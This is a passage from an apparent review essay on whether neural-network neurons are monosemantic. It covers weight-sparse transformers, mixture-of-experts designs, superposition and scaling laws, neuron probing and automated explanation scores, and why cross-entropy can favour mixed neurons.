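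At a similar loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than a dense model's. Reducing the number of nonzero weights at a fixed width made circuits smaller but the model less capable. Increasing the width at a fixed number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and the model more capable. The wider model can compute everything the narrower one can, since it can leave the extra units unused, and it has fewer nonzero weights per neuron. Gao and colleagues widened the model's linear channels along with its neurons, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of adding neurons.

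The resulting circuits can be simple. In the circuit for closing strings, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention step copies the second signal to the end of the string. Nine of the 41 edges connecting these components to the rest of the model were enough for the task. But some neurons and channels in the circuits also responded to other things in ordinary code, and the more complex circuits still spread concepts over several units. Gao and colleagues suggest that widths in the millions, which are typical of sparse autoencoders, might remove this remaining mixing.

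Comparing circuits by their number of edges favours sparse models even if their neurons are no cleaner, because sparse models have fewer edges between the same number of neurons. Ten neurons connected to ten others have 100 edges in a dense network, but only about ten if 90% of the connections are missing. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* counts units instead. Its author trained similar models on short stories and found that sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a less consistent result on the third.

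The post also gives reasons to doubt that a small circuit reflects what the full model does. In one test, the author changed a pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 units solved this nonsense task with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten units for the real task. Some units also changed meaning when the author removed the rest of the network. For example, one detected questions in the circuit but not in the full model. The author concludes that the circuit extraction method is flawed and leaves open whether sparse training itself makes models easier to understand.

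*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) proposes two complementary checks, neither relying on circuits, of whether a single weight has a meaning of its own. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models pass, far more than in dense models. This supports the idea that sparse connections reduce mixing, though the checks test weights, not neurons. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to become as efficient.

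### Wide layers that use a few experts at a time

A mixture-of-experts model also keeps computation low. It divides a layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token (a word or word fragment). The full layer is very wide, but most of its neurons are idle on any given input. Adding experts widens the layer and increases the number of stored weights, but active computation stays roughly constant.

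Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, first tested width in ordinary transformers trained on records of chess games. Chess gives a known set of properties to look for, such as which piece stands on a square. Their coverage score measures how well the best single neuron for each property predicts it, averaged over all the properties, with 1 as a perfect score. The score rose as they widened the hidden layer, which also added weights, and reached 0.53 with 8,192 neurons.

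They then compared a dense layer of 4,096 neurons with mixtures of eight experts of 2,048 neurons each, two of them active at a time. The number of active weights was the same, but the mixtures had four times as many neurons in total. The last column shows how well the neurons together recover the state of the board.

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (GELU) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
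| Standard mixture (Switch) | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X, the researchers' own design | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X uses ReLU neurons and sends each token to the experts predicted to have the fewest active neurons. Replacing GELU with ReLU in the experts cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. In the standard mixture, that change alone raised the reconstruction score from 0.734 to 0.829 but left coverage almost unchanged (0.424 against 0.418).

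The coverage score keeps only the best neuron for each property, so it can rise with width even if the typical neuron is no cleaner, as can the count of unique detectors in image networks. But extra neurons didn't always raise the score. Variants of two other mixture designs, Monet and PEER, scored between 0.283 and 0.323, below the dense model.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared 12 existing language models by testing how well a single neuron could identify each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a programming language. Neurons inside experts did better than neurons in dense models, and the advantage was larger in models that activated a smaller share of their experts.

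One comparison roughly controls for the number of weights. OLMoE, which has about seven billion weights and activates about one billion per token, beat the dense OLMo model with seven billion, so the number of weights is unlikely to explain the difference. But the researchers tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, and then chose the best expert for each concept. A neuron can seem to have a single meaning on those tokens because the router has already filtered out the inputs that would reveal its other meanings.

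In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) had each of 768 experts write to a single output of its own, whereas every active expert in a standard mixture adds to all of the layer's outputs. 38 experts are active per token. A language model described what activated each output, and the researchers scored how much better the description fitted that output than it fitted other outputs.

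The new design scored 0.523, a dense model 0.375 and a standard mixture 0.268. The two mixtures had the same number of experts and hidden neurons, so the gap between them came from how the experts' outputs were arranged, not from width. The new design and the dense model were matched on active computation, but the new design stored 274 million weights and the dense model 104 million. The scores are for the layer's linear outputs, which are not neurons in the sense used here. The standard mixture's outputs were the hardest to describe, but it predicted text best, with a loss of 2.22, compared with 2.42 for the new design and 2.45 for the dense model.

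## Whether language models ever have enough neurons

Chance collisions add to the number of mixed neurons only when a layer has nearly as many neurons as features, or more. If the layers of language models have far more features than neurons, most of their neurons must be mixed regardless of how training starts, and chance affects only which features share a neuron.

### Why features seem to outnumber neurons

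Word sequences are the clearest example of features that could outnumber a model's neurons. A language model receives "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase has a meaning that neither word has alone. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs. If one pair in ten thousand is worth recognizing, that makes 250,000 features, while the largest model in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* has 16,384 neurons in each layer.

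The researchers searched that study's models for neurons that respond to one of 21 such compounds but not to either word in other contexts. They found many that looked almost perfect, but on a much larger body of text the same neurons fired for a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. Summing the activations of three neurons that all respond to "social security", but otherwise to different things, identified the phrase almost perfectly. Only one pair of tokens can end at any given position, so these features never occur together. Chance collisions also survive best between features that never occur together, but it is hard to imagine a layer with more than enough neurons for all these features.

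The shortage of neurons may be worse in some layers than in others. Large incoming weights combined with strongly negative biases are a sign of superposition in idealized models, and the researchers found this pattern mostly in the first quarter of the layers. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broad contexts such as French text or Go code. This doesn't show that middle layers have enough neurons, because the most important features often had their own neurons even in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which had more features than neurons.

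Nobody can use any of this to count a layer's features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. Their largest autoencoder had 131,072 units, 256 for every neuron, and they argue that typical units are interpretable and that some match no single neuron. But the experimenter chooses the number of units, and a larger autoencoder often splits one unit of a smaller one into several. Shi and colleagues also point to autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting positions, yet scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description. If features are only a description, the researcher's choices partly determine their number,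 n, and therefore whether a layer counts as having enough neurons.

### Too many features for the vector between layers

The way language models improve as they grow provides indirect evidence. Each layer in these models reads from a shared vector and adds its output to it. Papers on scaling call the number of entries in this vector, d, the width of the model, but it is not the number of neurons. In Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text, each layer has 4d neurons.

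In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) adapted the compression network of Elhage and colleagues, giving it 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 hidden dimensions. Some features appeared more often than others, and an average input contained one. The researchers controlled the amount of superposition through the optimizer. The network dropped its rarer features when the optimizer steadily shrank all feature directions, and kept every feature when the optimizer pushed each direction towards length 1.

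If the network drops features, its loss is proportional to how often the dropped ones appear. Suppose that frequency falls with rank as rank^(−α), with α above 1. The loss then falls with the network's width d as d^(−(α−1)), so at α = 1.2, doubling d reduces the loss by only 13%. If the network keeps every feature, the loss falls roughly as 1/d for very different frequency distributions, with fitted exponents of 1.01 for exponentially decreasing frequencies, 1.0 for a power law and 0.89 for a linear decrease.

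The 1/d is the average squared overlap between two random unit vectors in d dimensions. If we rotate the axes so that one vector lies along the first axis, the overlap is the first entry of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d.

Careful arrangement can hardly improve on this. For n unit vectors, the matrix of all their overlaps has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to n. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all squared overlaps, and it is smallest when the eigenvalues are equal:

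$$\sum_{i,j}(w_i^\top w_j)^2\;\ge\; d\left(\frac{n}{d}\right)^2=\frac{n^2}{d}$$

Subtracting the n overlaps of vectors with themselves and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining pairs gives a minimum average of (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). With 50,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is only 8% below the random value.

Interference is proportional to overlap, so the squared error also falls as 1/d. But if α exceeds about 1.5, the loss falls faster than 1/d, apparently because most of it then comes from the rarest features, which overlap heavily.

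Liu and colleagues then turned to four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as features and took each token's row in the model's output matrix as its direction. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/d. They also measured the models' loss on four collections of text and fitted

$$L=\frac{C}{d^{\,a}}+L_0$$

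where L₀ depends on the model family and the text. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling d removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on size, where an exact 1/d law would remove half. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, imply 0.88 ± 0.06. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, for which a network that dropped its rare features would have an exponent near zero. The measured value fits a model that represents everything and accepts the overlap.

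### From the shared vector to the neurons

A crowded shared vector doesn't imply mixed neurons. The feature decoder of Jermyn and colleagues also had a crowded input, but it could give nearly every feature its own neuron. Tokens are a special case because the input matrix writes them into the vector and the output matrix reads them out, without using any neuron.

The result makes it less plausible that language models have enough neurons. If a model keeps many times more features in the vector than the vector has entries, a neuron layer four times as wide as the vector probably can't have a neuron for each feature. But whether a layer needs that many neurons depends on how many of those features it has to compute, which can't be determined from the loss.

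*Emergent phases of superposition* later refined the 1/d law, finding that for equally common features it holds only above a critical dimension. Below that dimension, the network drops some features entirely and the loss falls slowly. The critical dimension grows roughly as E ln(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number present in an input. With 10,000 features and 50 present at a time, that is about 265, up to a constant factor. The network therefore represents every feature long before it has a dimension for each, and adding dimensions between those two points only reduces the overlap between features. If neurons behaved the same way, layers across a wide range of widths would already represent every feature but still be too narrow for monosemantic neurons.

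The fits to real models also mix up different causes. Larger models usually have more layers as well as a longer shared vector, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their exponent covers both. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, therefore fitted separate terms:

$$L=\frac{c_\tau}{\tau^{1/3}}+\frac{c_d}{d}+\frac{c_\ell}{\ell}+L_0$$

where τ measures training time and ℓ is the number of layers. The formula fits Pythia and Chinchilla, though they call the evidence on d and ℓ from Pythia less conclusive because its models cover a limited range of sizes. For these fits they set the exponents to the theoretical values and adjusted only the coefficients, which is a weak test of the exponents, although fits with free exponents also worked well. By their formula, the best use of a fixed number of parameters makes the d term twice as large as the ℓ term, so depth would account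 for a third of the loss that depends on model size.

That formula also implies that d and ℓ should each grow as the cube root of the number of parameters. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained language models in 152 shapes with between 0.3 and 50 million parameters. The best depth grew as the 0.46 power of the parameter count, which leaves d to grow as roughly the 0.27 power. These are very small models trained with one recipe, so the mismatch may disappear at larger sizes. Shi and colleagues raise the more basic objection that one cannot identify the mechanism behind a whole network's loss from a matching exponent.

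### Following neurons from small models to large ones

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* examined neurons directly in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers chose more than 100 features in ten categories, such as programming languages, parts of speech and facts about people. For each feature, they trained classifiers called sparse probes to predict, using at most k neurons, whether the feature was present, and they lowered k from 256 to 1. If one neuron predicts a feature as well as 256 do, the model may have a dedicated neuron for it.

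On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature. This held for features for programming languages and facts, but the number hardly changed for parts of speech and compound words, and some of the simplest features of plain text were most concentrated in the smallest models.

The researchers suggest that two opposing processes occur as models grow. Some rarer features get their own neuron only when the model is large enough. Larger models also split features. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting. A probe for capital letters then needs several neurons, even though each is more specific.

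A neuron can be a good probe for one feature and still respond to others. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with a score above 0.95 out of 1, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare in the test data to affect the score. The researchers say that very rare secondary meanings would be even harder to rule out. Like the coverage score in the chess experiments, a one-neuron probe can also improve with size even if the typical neuron doesn't.

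They also set a single French neuron to zero, which raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest. The effect is 40 times smaller in the largest model, which has about 43 times as many neurons (524,288 against 12,288). This is about what one would expect if French used the same share of neurons in every model, so it doesn't show that the large model's French neuron is any less specific to French.

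Only part of that 43-fold increase comes from width. The largest model's layers are eight times as wide, and it has 32 of them instead of six. The Pythia family contains better comparisons, though none of these studies singled them out. The models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters both have 32 layers, with 10,240 and 16,384 neurons per layer. Between the models with 410 million and one billion parameters, the layers double in width while their number drops from 24 to 16. If the neurons changed in the same way in both comparisons, it would be hard to attribute the change to depth.

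### Scoring written explanations

OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* tried to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron based on the text passages that activated it most strongly. A language model then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text. The explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored 0.8 or more.

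In *Automated Interpretability*, their course notes on OpenAI's study, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report that explanation scores were lower for neurons in later layers and fell sharply as the explained model grew. OpenAI suggests that larger models may score badly because later layers are harder to explain. If so, the trend comes at least partly from depth and is weak evidence about width.

Low scores are also a poor measure of how many meanings a neuron has. Suppose a neuron fires equally often and equally strongly for k rare, unrelated things, and the explanation covers just one of them perfectly. The correlation is then about 1/√k, so an explanation that misses one of two meanings still scores 0.71. The average neuron in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL scored 0.147, which would correspond to about 46 meanings. Some neurons may have that many, but vague explanations and single meanings that are hard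 to describe must account for part of the low scores.

The researchers then searched layer 10 for combinations of neurons that were easier to explain, adjusting each combination, or direction, to raise its score. These directions averaged 0.718. The comparison favours them over the neurons because the search optimized only the directions for the score. Still, the result is consistent with the autoencoder finding that the neuron axes are not the most readable directions in these layers.

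Newer work suggests that giving each neuron a single explanation was part of the problem. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) grouped each neuron's activations by meaning and refined each explanation against the neuron's real activity. These explanations predicted activity significantly better than explanations written in one pass. The paper describes polysemantic neurons as widespread in large language models.

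A task can use few neurons even if each of them is mixed and also does unrelated work elsewhere. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that descriptions of a model's computations in terms of neurons are as sparse as descriptions in terms of autoencoder features. A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects, and small groups of neurons handled steps such as getting from a city to its state.

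### The claim that clean neurons diminish with scale

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, propose that larger models have fewer monosemantic neurons and that this is a key reason for their better performance. Part of their evidence is the French neuron again, whose removal hurt Pythia models less the larger they were. They also introduced a score that researchers can compute during training without any labelled features:

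$$\phi=\frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{S^2}$$

Here z is the neuron's output on the current input, and z̄ and S² are the mean and variance of its earlier outputs. The score measures how unusual an activation is. A neuron that is either on or off, and on for a fraction p of inputs, scores (1 − p)/p whenever it is on. A neuron that fires for two unrelated features, each present in 0.5% of inputs, therefore scores 99, while a clean neuron for one feature present in 10% of inputs scores 9. The score is higher for neurons that fire rarely, which clean neurons often do but mixed ones can do too.

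In a follow-up, *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) added labelled data. They tested 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models on labelled collections, one of which contained text in nine languages. For each neuron, they found the label with the highest average score and compared its scores with those on all inputs using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The statistic fell as the models grew, and they concluded that larger models are less monosemantic.

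Splitting could produce the same decline. Suppose the nine languages are equally common and neurons are either on or off. A neuron that is on for all French text and nothing else scores 0.89. One that is on for all French and all Greek text scores 0.78, although it is mixed. One that is on only for legal French, a quarter of the French text, scores 0.22, although it has one meaning. A narrow meaning therefore lowers the score far more than a second broad meaning does, and according to the probing study, larger models should have neurons with narrow meanings.

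*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) disputes the claim, finding no clear relation between monosemanticity and model size. It also found that preference tuning, a later stage of training that steers a model towards answers people prefer, raised monosemanticity by the paper's measure, so training can change the measure without adding neurons. That measure is also a proxy, based on how decorrelated a model's features are, so the two sides are not measuring quite the same thing. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) considers it unsettled whether researchers should encourage or suppress monosemantic neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues, who had people judge the units in image models, also found no gain from scale.

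### How cross-entropy can reward a mixed neuron

A shortage of neurons can make neurons polysemantic even when researchers prevent superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried to train language models without superposition by making activations very sparse, in the extreme case allowing only one neuron to fire at a time, but individual neurons remained polysemantic. They trace this to cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

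Their example has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together. Each feature determines a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when the neuron is on. When it is off, the model must spread its prediction over three tokens, at a loss of ln 3. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. A mixed neuron that fires for both A and B gives a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, because the model always splits its prediction between two tokens.

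The layer is not in superposition, because nothing in it distinguishes A from B. The neuron represents "A or B" and the model guesses between them. With n features, of which the neuron fires for k, the loss is

$$L(k)=\frac{k}{n}\ln k+\frac{n-k}{n}\ln(n-k)$$

The loss is ln n, where n is the number of features, minus the information that the neuron's state carries. That information is greatest when the neuron is on half the time. With 100 features, a neuron that responds to one feature lowers the loss by 0.056, and a neuron that responds to 50 lowers it by 0.69.

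The mixed neuron has no such advantage under squared error. A model that spreads its prediction evenly over k tokens has a squared error of 1 − 1/k, and averaging over both states of the neuron gives (n − 2)/n for every k from 1 to n − 1. In the four-feature example, the clean neuron and the mixed one both give an average error of ½. Bricken and colleagues note that the two neurons can have equal squared error, and that the clean one can have lower error if some features matter more than others. Sparse autoencoders train on squared error, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

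The preference also holds in wider layers, as long as features outnumber neurons. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons for 1,000 such features, exactly one of which is active on each input. If each neuron covers ten features, the loss is ln 10, or 2.3. If 99 neurons cover one feature each and the last covers the remaining 901, the loss is 6.1. With 1,000 neurons, one per feature, the loss is zero, and putting two features on the same neuron would raise it by 0.0014.

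This is a problem for the scarcity view as earlier sections developed it, from toy models trained on squared error. In those models, a layer that cannot use superposition represents the most important features cleanly and ignores the rest. Under cross-entropy, the same layer lumps features together. Removing superposition therefore doesn't guarantee clean neurons, and the capacity formula would not detect this kind of mixing because it measures overlap between directions. The basic claim of the scarcity view still holds, since the neurons are mixed because there are too few of them.

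The argument has little bearing on the chance account, which concerns layers with enough neurons. In those layers, cross-entropy favours separate neurons, but the gain of 0.0014 for a single pair may be too small to affect training. The argument also doesn't address the view that wide layers spread each feature over many neurons, because its example assumes that one neuron fires at a time.

Bricken and colleagues conclude that architectural changes cannot make a language model fully monosemantic. The arithmetic supports this only for models with fewer neurons than features, which they believe is the usual case. Gao and colleagues suggest that widths in the millions might remove the mixing that remained in their weight-sparse transformers, and the arithmetic does not rule this out.
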